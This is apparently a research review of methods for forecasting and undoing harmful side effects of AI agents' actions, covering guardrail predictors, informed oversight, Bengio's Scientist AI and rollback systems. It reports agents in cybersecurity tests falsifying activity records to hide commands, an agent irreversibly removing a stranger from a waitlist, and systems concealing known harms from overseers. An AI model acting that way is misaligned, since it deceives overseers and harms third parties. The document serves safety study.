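|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 970 |

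The predictor is right about 10 + 970 = 980 actions, so its accuracy is 98%. But its recall, the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 10/20 = 50%. A predictor that never flags anything is also right about 980 actions, so it has the same accuracy but a recall of zero. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is also 50% for the first predictor.

Zhao and colleagues found this problem in real forecasts. They gave seven models the history of a run and a proposed action, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. The digital forecasts covered up to six actions, including the proposed one, and the household forecasts covered three. As the forecasts reached further ahead, several models' accuracy stayed fairly steady, but their recall fell sharply after the first action. The models also became worse at naming a rule the agent would break. The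 decline was uneven. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments, kept its recall comparatively stable when it judged the later action directly.

Long forecasts are hard partly because the predictor has to guess what the agent will do next as well as what those actions will cause. If an agent checks a report, drafts a summary and then publishes private data, a predictor making its forecast at the first step can miss the harm because it didn't predict the publication. Giving the predictor the full rules for the task often improved recall but didn't always give the highest accuracy, so choosing the most accurate predictor could mean choosing one that misses more harm.

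Guardrail developers don't always report recall, the share of unsafe cases a guardrail catches, though it is one of the figures that matter most. When Chen, Liao and colleagues tested SafePred on individual actions, they reported 90.6% accuracy and a 4.5% false alarm rate, but not recall. Yu and colleagues reported that SeerGuard's model, tested on 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe, flagged 79% of the unsafe runs. Only 66% of its flags were correct, which means it also flagged about 40% of the safe runs.

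A predictor's precision in a test where half the cases are harmful doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where harm is rarer. In 1,000 runs with 20 unsafe ones, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 16 correct flags and 394 false alarms, so only 4% of the flags would be right. The real number of false alarms might well be lower, since the researchers matched their safe runs to risky situations.

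Letting the agent try again makes missed harm more likely. Suppose recall is 50% and the agent proposes three different harmful versions of an action. If the predictor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. In practice errors aren't independent, and many revisions are safer. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns more generally that a search for acceptable actions tends to select those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

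### Spoiling the forecast, and checking it

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use a forecast's content by keeping the veto and altering the feedback in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, damaged its key words, replaced it with filler of similar length, or reversed the whole forecast so that risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. In another test, they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the observed result instead of a prediction. Some of the results for Qwen on the digital workflows follow.

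| Feedback | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary veto | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Veto with unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Veto with reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Veto using the observed result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Qwen's adherence rose when the explanation was unrelated, and rose further when the forecast was backwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains needn't come from faithful use of valid predictions. The result for the unrelated explanation is less surprising because the veto still rested on a real forecast. That test and the other three that altered only the explanation kept the world model's original judgment of whether the action was risky. The agent lost the reason for each refusal, however, and its completion score fell by 10.5 points. A useful explanation seems to help Qwen more with finding another way to finish the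 job than with avoiding rule violations. For Gemini, adherence also fell when the explanation was empty, unrelated or damaged.

Reversing the forecasts produced the highest adherence of all because most actions are harmless, so the reversed forecasts blocked most of them and left the agent few chances to break rules. Gemini reached a perfect adherence score of 100 with reversed forecasts, but its completion score was 4.7. Any guardrail can score well on safety by stopping the agent from working, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

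Using the observed result made no difference for Qwen or GLM, but it raised Gemini's adherence from 72.2 under the ordinary veto to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion. Better information can therefore help some agents a good deal. Violations remained in every case because the check covers one action at a time and only the harms that the environment's safety rules can detect. The agent can still do something unsafe later with a result that was harmless when checked.

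### Why the developers report better results

The developers' own tests gave much more favourable results than those of Zhao and colleagues. Wang, Ren and colleagues report that SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score on ToolEmu from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. Xiong and colleagues report that attacks and other unsafe outcomes fell from an average of 39.7% to 7.1% across four benchmarks, with no loss on harmless tasks. Several differences help explain the gap.

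Zhao and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to predict an action's effects. They did not test specially trained models like those used in SafeMCP, JANUS and SeerGuard. Training seems to matter a great deal. In SeerGuard's tests, a model trained only to predict phone screens flagged 51% of unsafe runs, compared with 79% for a model of the same size with safety training. The new test is therefore stronger evidence about prompted guardrails like SafePred than about the other three systems.

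The threats also differ, because many of the developers' tests use planted instructions, which a guard can often recognise from what it can already see, without forecasting. JANUS gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Xiong and colleagues varied how much of each run their guard saw in three benchmarks. Unsafe outcomes averaged 43.2% with no guard, 28.0% when the guard saw the first quarter of the run, 17.5% when it saw the first half, and 7.2% when it saw everything. The guard therefore has some foresight, but much of its success depends on evidence that appears late.

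Some of the favourable results also come from simulations close to the training data. SafeMCP's developers trained it with tools from ToolEmu and then tested it there, with GPT-4o both imitating the environment and scoring the runs. They kept the test instructions separate, and two of them checked the scores by hand. On an unfamiliar benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%, a large gain but still well below 99%.

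Cost also depends on the design. SafeMCP reduced the total cost of the ToolEmu runs from $2.42 to $1.50, because its guard is a small model and the agent took fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues used the same model for both agent and guard, and every revision required another check. Their sixfold increase therefore applies to that arrangement, and a smaller guard might avoid much of it.

The best evidence that forecasts themselves help comes from JANUS. On the same three benchmarks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.2% when the guard wrote a summary of what it expected to happen next, 12.3% when it judged without one, and 5.2% when it received a summary of what actually happened. The comparison slightly favours forecasting, because the guard was trained to rely on a summary. But it still suggests that a specialised predictor can supply useful information, and that a more accurate one would supply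 more.

A veto seems worth having for a company that uses an agent on digital work today, if the company can accept the cost and some unfinished tasks. The evidence for optional advice is too weak for the company to rely on it. Before using either, the company should measure recall on the kinds of harm it faces, including side effects that no attacker planned.

### What a usable forecast must state

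A label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't give a manager enough to decide with. A usable forecast states four things.

The forecast should name what will change and for whom. "Customers can't place orders while the index builds" describes an effect that the manager can weigh, while "creates an index" describes only the action. Naming the effect also makes it possible to check the forecast afterwards.

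Whether an action is worth checking first depends partly on the probability of harm. Suppose a build has a 5% chance of stalling orders at a cost of £2,000. The expected loss is £100, so it's worth spending £10 of the manager's time on a check. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only £2 and the check costs more than it saves. This comparison doesn't work for losses that would ruin the shop. Nor can a risk score, such as the 0.45 for pouring water, be used this way unless someone has shown that it behaves like a probability, so that about one in ten actions scored at 10% cause harm. *ProbGuard* (2025) aims for a more usable number by estimating the probability that a particular safety rule will continue to hold, given the run so far, and intervenes when that probability gets too low. A predictor may also report a probability that differs from its actual estimate.

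Deleting old logs may do no harm for months, until an auditor asks for them. A forecast that covers only the next screen can be correct and still miss this. The forecast's horizon should be in units that suit the harm, such as hours or months, because a count of the agent's next six actions is little help in predicting when an audit will happen. Recall measured at one horizon also shouldn't be used as an estimate of recall at a longer one.

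*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) acknowledges that simulated environments can't fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools or conflicts between finishing a task and obeying safety limits. Other omissions depend on the action being simulated. A forecast for the shop might read: "There is a 95% probability that new orders will wait while the index builds. The expected duration is 10 to 15 minutes. The simulation did not model how many customers will leave, other jobs running on the database, or what happens if the build fails." Because the forecast doesn't cover lost customers, the manager should look up how many orders usually arrive at that time of day before letting the agent start.

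## Asking an AI system to predict harm and deciding whether to believe it

The simplest way to forecast side effects is to ask an AI system to predict them. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, can ask the agent that proposed the action or a separate model. Either will usually give a fluent answer, but the overseer needs a reason beyond fluency to believe it. The answer may leave out an effect because the system didn't predict it, or because the system predicted it but didn't report it.

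### Known, hidden and unknown effects

Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent what will happen if it builds an index on the live database.

| Effect | What the agent has worked out | What it tells the manager | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and reported | Orders will wait | "Orders will wait for about twelve minutes" | A manager who understands the answer and acts on it |
| Known and hidden | Orders will wait | "The report will get faster" | A way to find out what the agent knows, or a forecaster with no reason to hide it |
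| Unknown | Only that the report will get faster | "The report will get faster" | More information, a better forecaster or a trial on a copy |

The manager gets the same reply whether the agent is hiding the delay or never thought of it, although the remedies are different.

An agent might hide an effect if its training rewarded finished tasks and an honest answer would lead the manager to refuse. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe agents that concealed their actions during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in 2026. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their activity records. Some developed ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

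A single action can also have both known and unknown effects. Lu and Bengio recount an Australian news report about a man who asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist. The man told it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The agent almost certainly knew that someone would lose their place, but the account doesn't show whether it knew that the loss would be permanent.

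### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is the problem of judging a system that has information its overseer lacks. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* discusses Paul Christiano's example of plagiarism. An AI system with access to a library has to write an original critical analysis, and the overseer reads the result and sets the reward. If the system copies a passage from an obscure book, it has information about the source that the overseer might have to search the whole library to find. If the search fails, the copied passage gets the same reward as original work.

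A more intelligent overseer can have the same trouble. In an example from jessicat, a system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only some of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match those numbers, so it can't tell whether the numbers belong to a complete solution. A manager judging side effects can face a similar problem, because the agent may have read logs and settings that the manager has never opened.

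One remedy is to watch the work as well as the result, for example by recording which books the system opens or by reading its reasoning, but the overseer then has to understand what it sees. *Improbable Oversight* instead lets the overseer name forbidden actions and sets the rewards so that the system always does better by avoiding them. With a large enough penalty, even a small chance of detection could deter the system. If copying gains 0.2 in reward and the overseer catches one case in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 200. But a system that learns only from rewards it has received might never encounter a penalty that rare.

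*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, uses informed oversight as a general principle. It uses the word "misalignment" only for cases where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. An overseer could rule this out by knowing everything the system knew when it produced an output, and by approving only the outputs that deserve it. If a plan has harmful side effects, the overseer asks the system to describe them. The system either answers honestly or hides them, and hiding them should leave traces in its internal processing.

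Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly, to include information that a model can't put into words but that researchers could extract with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. This makes the principle harder to meet, because an overseer has to find information that the model may be unable to report. They considered interpretability research too immature in 2025 to check whether a model's explanation matches its reasoning, and wrote that they didn't know whether informed oversight would work in practice.

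### Effects the system never considered

Shah and colleagues note that informed oversight doesn't cover accidental side effects that the system didn't know about, such as when a newly designed compound turns out to have destructive properties. An overseer who could read everything in the system still wouldn't find the reason for the harm, because it is a fact about the world that the system doesn't know.

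In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that reading an AI system's thoughts might not reveal that its plan would harm people. He argued that people did not intend most of the extinctions they caused, which happened because they cleared forests or sprayed pesticides for other reasons. An AI system carrying out a very large project could harm people in the same way. It would never need to think about harming anyone, so an overseer reading its thoughts would see no warning. The overseer would have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan without the system's help.

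The overseer could ask directly whether a plan will kill many people. Wentworth replies that a plan could destroy things people value in countless other ways, and nobody will think of all the right questions. In Wentworth's view, asking the AI system which questions to ask doesn't solve this, because only a system that already understands and shares people's priorities could give a good answer.

Defenders of oversight reply that detecting deliberate deception is worthwhile even if it leaves accidents to other methods. They add that an overseer can use several models, trained and prompted differently, to look for harmful effects, which makes it less likely that they all miss the same one, and that developers can train a system on many varied cases where it should have considered other people's welfare, in the hope that it learns to do so generally.

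How serious the objection is depends on why the effect is unknown. A language model that has read PostgreSQL's manual can probably explain that a standard index build blocks writes, but it may propose the build without mentioning this. A better question helps here, such as "Who else uses this table, and what will they be unable to do while the command runs?" The manager can ask this without knowing about locks. Better questions don't help with the new compound because the information doesn't exist yet.

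Shah and colleagues class harms that a system didn't foresee as mistakes. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. Similarly, a medical system that reads only digital records can miss what staff tell each other in person. More capable systems should make fewer mistakes, but better reasoning can't supply a conversation that nobody recorded. The plan's other remedies are

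- keeping AI systems out of situations where a few actions could cause extreme harm,
- checking each action against safety limits before it takes effect, as one system for cooling data centres did, and
- introducing the system in stages, starting where mistakes cost little.

They expect mistakes to cause far fewer disasters than misuse or misalignment, with new technologies and military uses as the most likely exceptions. That judgement is about harm to humanity as a whole, so a shop could still lose a great deal from a mistake.

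### A predictor that gains nothing from its answers

An overseer who suspects an agent of hiding an action's effects can ask a different system to predict them, choosing one that gains nothing if the action goes ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) introduced a proposal for such a system, called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a mathematical form.

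The central part is a predictor, Q, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns the probability that y is true. Q is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a set of starting assumptions on a fixed collection of data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, which includes people's attempts to persuade, deceive and get what they want. Bengio and colleagues try to keep Q from acquiring those aims by changing how it receives the data.

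Before training, a preparation step labels every record as either a direct observation or something somebody communicated. Lu and Bengio give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The record becomes "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true even if the product is unsafe. The predictor must then estimate separately whether the product is safe. To train it to do this, a second trained component, the Explainer, generates statements that might account for each record. Whenever somebody has made a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. If many laboratories report the same property of a compound, a single fact about the compound can explain all the reports.

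Ordinary code called the scaffold surrounds the predictor, receives the goal, proposes actions and decides what to do with the predictions. In an example from Lu and Bengio, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with limits people set in advance.

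### When the guardrail blocks an action

The designers first describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. For the shop, H might be "customers are unable to place orders for more than five minutes". The predictor estimates the probability of H if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. Releasing an answer also counts as an action, because people may act on it. The guardrail computes

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | act) − logit Q(H | withhold)),

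where logit p is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It blocks the action if Δ is at least a chosen threshold, α.

Suppose the probability of harm is 2% if the scaffold releases an answer and 1% if it withholds it. The log-odds are ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, so their difference Δ is about 0.70. The guardrail blocks the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and releases it at 1.0.

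| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Δ | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Blocked | Released |
| 1% | 4% | 1.42 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Blocked | Released |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Released | Released |

Using log-odds makes the rule strict about rare events and lenient where harm is already likely. In the last row, the release adds ten percentage points of risk and still passes the stricter threshold. The rule suits rare catastrophes, but an owner worried about everyday losses should also limit the absolute increase in risk.

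Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten actions each raise the log-odds by 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 allows every one. If the increases add together, they raise a 1% risk to 58%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest dividing it among the releases. They have not yet worked out how the two limits relate in a real system.

The comparison also depends on withholding being the cautious choice. Withholding an answer usually is, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may be worse than letting it finish. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a safe fallback and their own threshold.

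Finally, someone has to choose H. The paper leaves this unresolved and remarks that a definition of harm that withstands determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A broad description helps because the predictor can consider several readings, and a plausible dangerous one raises the estimated risk. This partly answers Wentworth, since nobody has to list every route to the harm. But if H mentions only data loss, the guardrail is not set up to block the stalled orders.

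### Training that takes no account of consequences

If developers trained and released several predictors, then kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they might select one whose forecasts push events in a predictable direction. Consequence-invariant training prevents this by requiring that nothing in the training process, including the choice of which version to keep, depend on what a predictor's answers cause. Developers can add later observations to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them.

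Bengio and colleagues define the idea with a symmetry. Let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the starting assumptions. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such swap. The exact posterior always has this property, because the data lie in the past and the swap leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. A partly trained predictor may lack it, so the requirement applies to training, which must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike.

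A simple case shows what this prevents. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor releases a forecast from 25% to 75% that the counter will move up, that forecast becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the counter toward 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

Swapping up and down changes nothing in the starting assumptions, so an invariant predictor must give the same probability to "up" at 5 as to "down" at −5. The steering predictor gives 75% to the first and 25% to the second, so it is not invariant. But a predictor that always pushes the counter back towards 0 is invariant, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on the world having suitable symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how often it does.

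### The chance of getting a dangerous predictor

Training without a reward for consequences could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than the limit for the whole deployment. They sort predictors into bands, B, according to how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then

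P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | B) · P(B) ≤ C · R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the limit would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The proof is short, but the limit's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small.

The argument for a small R is that a major harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 risky replies to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

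The weakest assumption is that errors are independent, because a single flaw could cause all of them at once. If 1% of predictors treated all friendly messages as harmless, the dangerous share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training, so predictors with such a flaw should fit the training data worse. They also argue that C should be small, since nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. Neither number can be calculated in practice. Searching trained predictors for dangerous ones could show that an estimate of R is too low, but finding none wouldn't prove the estimate right.

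The argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors, but one ordinary wrong estimate is enough to stall the shop. Scientist AI mainly addresses hidden effects and gives no comparable guarantee about unknown ones.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A released forecast can alter the event it describes, which was also the difficulty with oracles. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor answer a conditional question: if the scaffold releases the figure q, how likely is y? The scaffold then looks for a figure that stays correct after its release:

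q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The "do" means that the predictor treats the forecast's release as an outside intervention. Otherwise, releasing a forecast of 10% for a startup might count as evidence that the startup already had hidden problems. An intervention can affect only what happens afterwards, such as whether investors pull out.

In Heitzig's startup example, 50% fails this test because announcing it to the founder would bring the chance of success to about 42%. The figures 10%, 80% and 90% all pass, although 80% is unstable because a slightly lower announcement starts a slide towards 10%. The scaffold has to choose among the three by written rules that people can audit, and one permitted rule is to prefer the figure with the lowest predicted harm. If the harm is the startup failing, that rule would probably select 90%, and the scaffold would then be openly steering the founder's future.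 If no figure passes, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest to passing.

Reporting a range, as Heitzig proposes for oracles, would avoid that choice. If the startup's chance with no forecast is 40%, the narrowest version of the range runs from 10% to 40%. It omits 80% and 90% because repeated forecasting from 40% leads down to 10%. A more neutral version runs from 10% to 90%.

Heitzig also suggests giving the guardrail a range for the probability of harm, so that it could allow an action, block it or refer it to a person. Suppose the probability is 1% if the scaffold withholds an answer and between 1% and 3% if it releases one. The midpoint, 2%, passes at a threshold of 1.0. The upper end gives a Δ of 1.12, so a guardrail that used it would stop and ask a person. This seems a sensible way to handle uncertainty, provided the range includes the true value.

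### Limits and outside criticism

Bengio and colleagues concede that their safety argument doesn't cover harm caused when an honest predictor is wrong because it lacks data or computing power. For example, if its data never mentioned that building an index blocks orders, it may honestly report a low risk. They also concede that the argument doesn't show that the code that acts is safe, since a scaffold can combine an honest predictor with an untrustworthy agent or be used by someone with bad intentions.

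The Explainer states its reasons in sentences that people can inspect, but the predictor's internal workings might also contain information that can't be put into words. Bengio and colleagues argue that their bound still applies, because the predictor would have to make the same rare pattern of errors for this information to stay hidden.

The paper also doesn't provide a program for labelling the data, only a specification of what the labelling must achieve. This is a large omission because the design doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to label a vast collection of text and train a predictor on it from scratch. If a claim were mislabelled as an observation, the predictor would learn it as fact.

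*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) criticises the 2025 version of the proposal. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. A filter for such a model has to either let some harmful outputs through or block some safe ones. This means that no guardrail of this kind can be guaranteed to work on every model. However, the proof uses models built specifically to defeat filters, so the side effects of ordinary agents may still be predictable.

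Ball and colleagues also raise a practical objection. The 2025 proposal accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it checks, so they ask why anyone with such a predictor would still use the untrusted agent. One answer is that judging a plan is different from finding one, so the predictor can estimate the risks of a patch without being able to write it. In the 2026 design, the scaffold can also search for plans itself, although checking thousands of candidates might take more computation than asking an agent for a good one.

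Ball and colleagues add that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. For such actions, an honest prediction should include wide uncertainty, and the owner must either give up the action or try it where a bad result would do little damage.

The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. It proposes testing whether a predictor gives consistent answers when a question is reworded, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "somebody said x". Zhao and colleagues found mixed results for guardrails, but they prompted general-purpose models to forecast, so their results are weak evidence for or against a predictor trained this way.

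A company can already use parts of the idea by getting forecasts from a model that isn't rewarded when the task is finished, and asking it to compare acting with not acting. It can also avoid choosing forecasters by how many actions they approve, because that would favour optimistic ones. A separate ordinary model may still miss the same side effects as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer. Before relying on the model, the company should ask it about actions whose side effects are already known, such as the index build, and count how many of those side effects it names without a hint.

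## Trying actions out first and making them reversible

Forecasts are least reliable for actions that nobody has tried. An agent can often try such an action somewhere harmless, hold it back until someone has reviewed it, or keep a way to undo it. The methods, roughly from least to most demanding, are a dry run, a run on a copy, a staged substitute, a snapshot and a compensating action. Ways to undo actions are rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, covers 435 works, of which only 27 have any way to roll back.

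### Dry runs and copies

A dry run lists the changes a command would make without making them. Before the shop's agent deletes some old test orders, it can run a query that shows every row matching the same condition. If the query returns 40,000 rows and the manager expected 40, the condition is wrong. The check takes seconds, but it must not change anything itself. A database query that begins with SELECT looks like a read but can call a function that writes, as Waghmare and Sufi warn in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). A dry run also covers only the changes its developers thought to list. For the index build, it would probably list only the new index.

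The manager can learn more by building the index on a copy and measuring how long the build takes, how much disk space the index needs and how much faster the report becomes. These figures may differ on the live database, which has newer data and is serving customers at the same time.

The build also locks the orders table in the copy, but nobody notices because nobody is placing orders there. The agent can expose the lock by running a small program that adds an invented order every second. If the invented orders stop for eleven minutes, the manager learns about the lock without having known to look for it, though a copy can't show how many real customers would give up on ordering.

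A copy also has to be cut off from the real systems, which PocketOS's test environment was not. If the copy still contains the password for the shop's email service, a test can send real messages to customers.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) automates this for files. For each task, it gives the agent a private version of its workspace, where only the agent sees its changes. Commands run in a temporary copy with no network access by default. Cordon checks the whole task before applying or discarding the changes. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside a permitted folder but deleted enough files to exceed a limit, so Cordon discarded the deletions. Copying takes longer for larger workspaces, and the protection covers only tools whose effects Cordon can observe.

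### Holding the action back

An agent can't usefully try out an email on a copy, because an email's effect comes from someone receiving it. The agent can instead save a draft, a staged substitute that records what it intends to send without committing to it. Chen's insurance contract, which specifies such substitutes in advance, also replaces a payment with a draft payment for approval and a financial trade with a simulated one.

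Software can hold back an action even if the agent tries to carry it out. Cordon keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until the task passes its check. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and writes to a team channel. Each step is ordinary, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon records that the message came from the log, so it can catch the disclosure before it sends the message. Its developers built 45 workflows with similar risks. An ordinary agent completed the harmful action in all 45, adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. This is probably a best case, since the same team designed the system and the tests.

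Holding back every action would stop some tasks from working. An agent booking a holiday, for example, needs real confirmations from the airline and the hotel before it can continue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets reservations go through at once and holds only the confirmation email, telling the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, it released all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This works only if someone has labelled the email tool as irreversible. It also can't help an agent that needs a reply to the email, since nobody can answer it until it is sent.

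### Saving the state before a write

A snapshot is a saved record of something's state, taken so that someone can restore it later. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, builds snapshots into a design where the process that runs the language model can't carry out any action. It sends proposals to a second process, which checks and executes them. Before the second process overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle does the following:

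1. It saves the complete contents of the affected file, along with its metadata.
2. It links the snapshot to the action, the time and the checker's decision.
3. It protects the snapshot from changes by the agent.
4. It restores the saved state if the user gives a rollback command.

By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. An agent that overwrites 150 files in one run could therefore cause the first 50 snapshots to be deleted before anyone notices a problem.

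Fokou tested the design by feeding 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checker. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate calls. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the legitimate calls. These are good results for prevention, but Fokou reports no test in which Chronicle restored anything.

Cordon's developers tested restoration on five scripted tasks in which an agent makes a mistake, running each task three times. After Cordon's rollback, the work could resume in all 15 trials. The restore command in Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences and failed every trial because it ignores untracked files. A more thorough Git cleanup passed 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

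Restoring the old state perfectly can also erase later work by others. Waghmare and Sufi had a second writer change a different paragraph after the agent's edit. Restoring the file saved before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which uses the saved original to separate the two sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

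If the shop restored a snapshot of its whole database after the index build, it would lose every order placed since the snapshot. A list of the existing indexes and their definitions is more useful, because the agent can use it to remove the new index and rebuild any that it deleted. If the agent might alter the orders themselves, the shop also needs a full backup stored somewhere the agent can't reach, unlike PocketOS's backup. Even a separate backup can contain a mistake that nobody noticed before the shop made the backup.

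### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may counteract the effects, as when someone cancels a hotel booking. Database researchers have used compensating actions since 1987 in sagas, which split a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pair each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If step j fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁, compensating for the completed steps from last to first.

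*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight to Berlin. To do this, it must keep the booking references, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the models' memory. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees, so the final state is acceptable but differs from the original.

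Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. In one, a traffic accident at 1:00 pm disrupts a plan already under way. DeepSeek R1 had a driver set off for the airport at 1:00, although he had reached it at 12:40. SagaLLM avoids such errors by keeping a log of completed steps that later plans can't rewrite. The cases suggest that a reliable log helps agents replan, but they don't show that compensation works, because there were no bookings to cancel.

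Mohammadi and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave every tool call in a simulated retail service a 30% chance of a fault, far above what most real services would have, and counted the tasks that succeeded without leftover effects. Atomix achieved this on 57% of tasks, while compensation alone did so on no more than 7%. Restarting from a saved checkpoint achieved 53%, but 30 tasks are too few to tell whether Atomix was better. Atomix helped most when a call took effect but failed before reporting back, a case where compensation is a weak safeguard because the system doesn't know which steps happened.

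It also helps to plan how to undo an action before taking it. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier systems because people can inspect their rollback steps only after execution, and instead works out a recovery sequence in advance. For the live index build, the sequence would be "drop the new index". A manager who reads that before approving the build can ask which of the build's effects would remain.

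### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into classes by what someone could do about them afterwards. They assume that each call works as requested, so the classes don't cover malfunctions.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Show the pending changes in Git | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | Someone saved the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Go ahead, then notify |
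| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Create a database table, which a second command can remove | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Send a document to an outsider | Never without explicit permission |

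Each tool starts with a class based on its broadest effect. Rules can lower the class for narrowly defined calls, such as one that only previews a file edit. If no rule matches, the starting class applies. An unknown tool normally counts as R4. A company can also lower a class by arranging a snapshot, as long as the snapshot is confirmed to exist before the call runs. Snapshots cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

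R3 includes effects on availability, so building the index on the live database belongs in R3 even though one command removes the index. As with the effect types described earlier, this classification works only if whoever writes the record knows about the lock.

The software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from its own rules, and it is less certain that those rules are right. The authors drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but the review gave only two tools that class. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could undo it. One reviewer with AI help can't show which ratings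 are correct, but a company should probably test any "restorable" rating.

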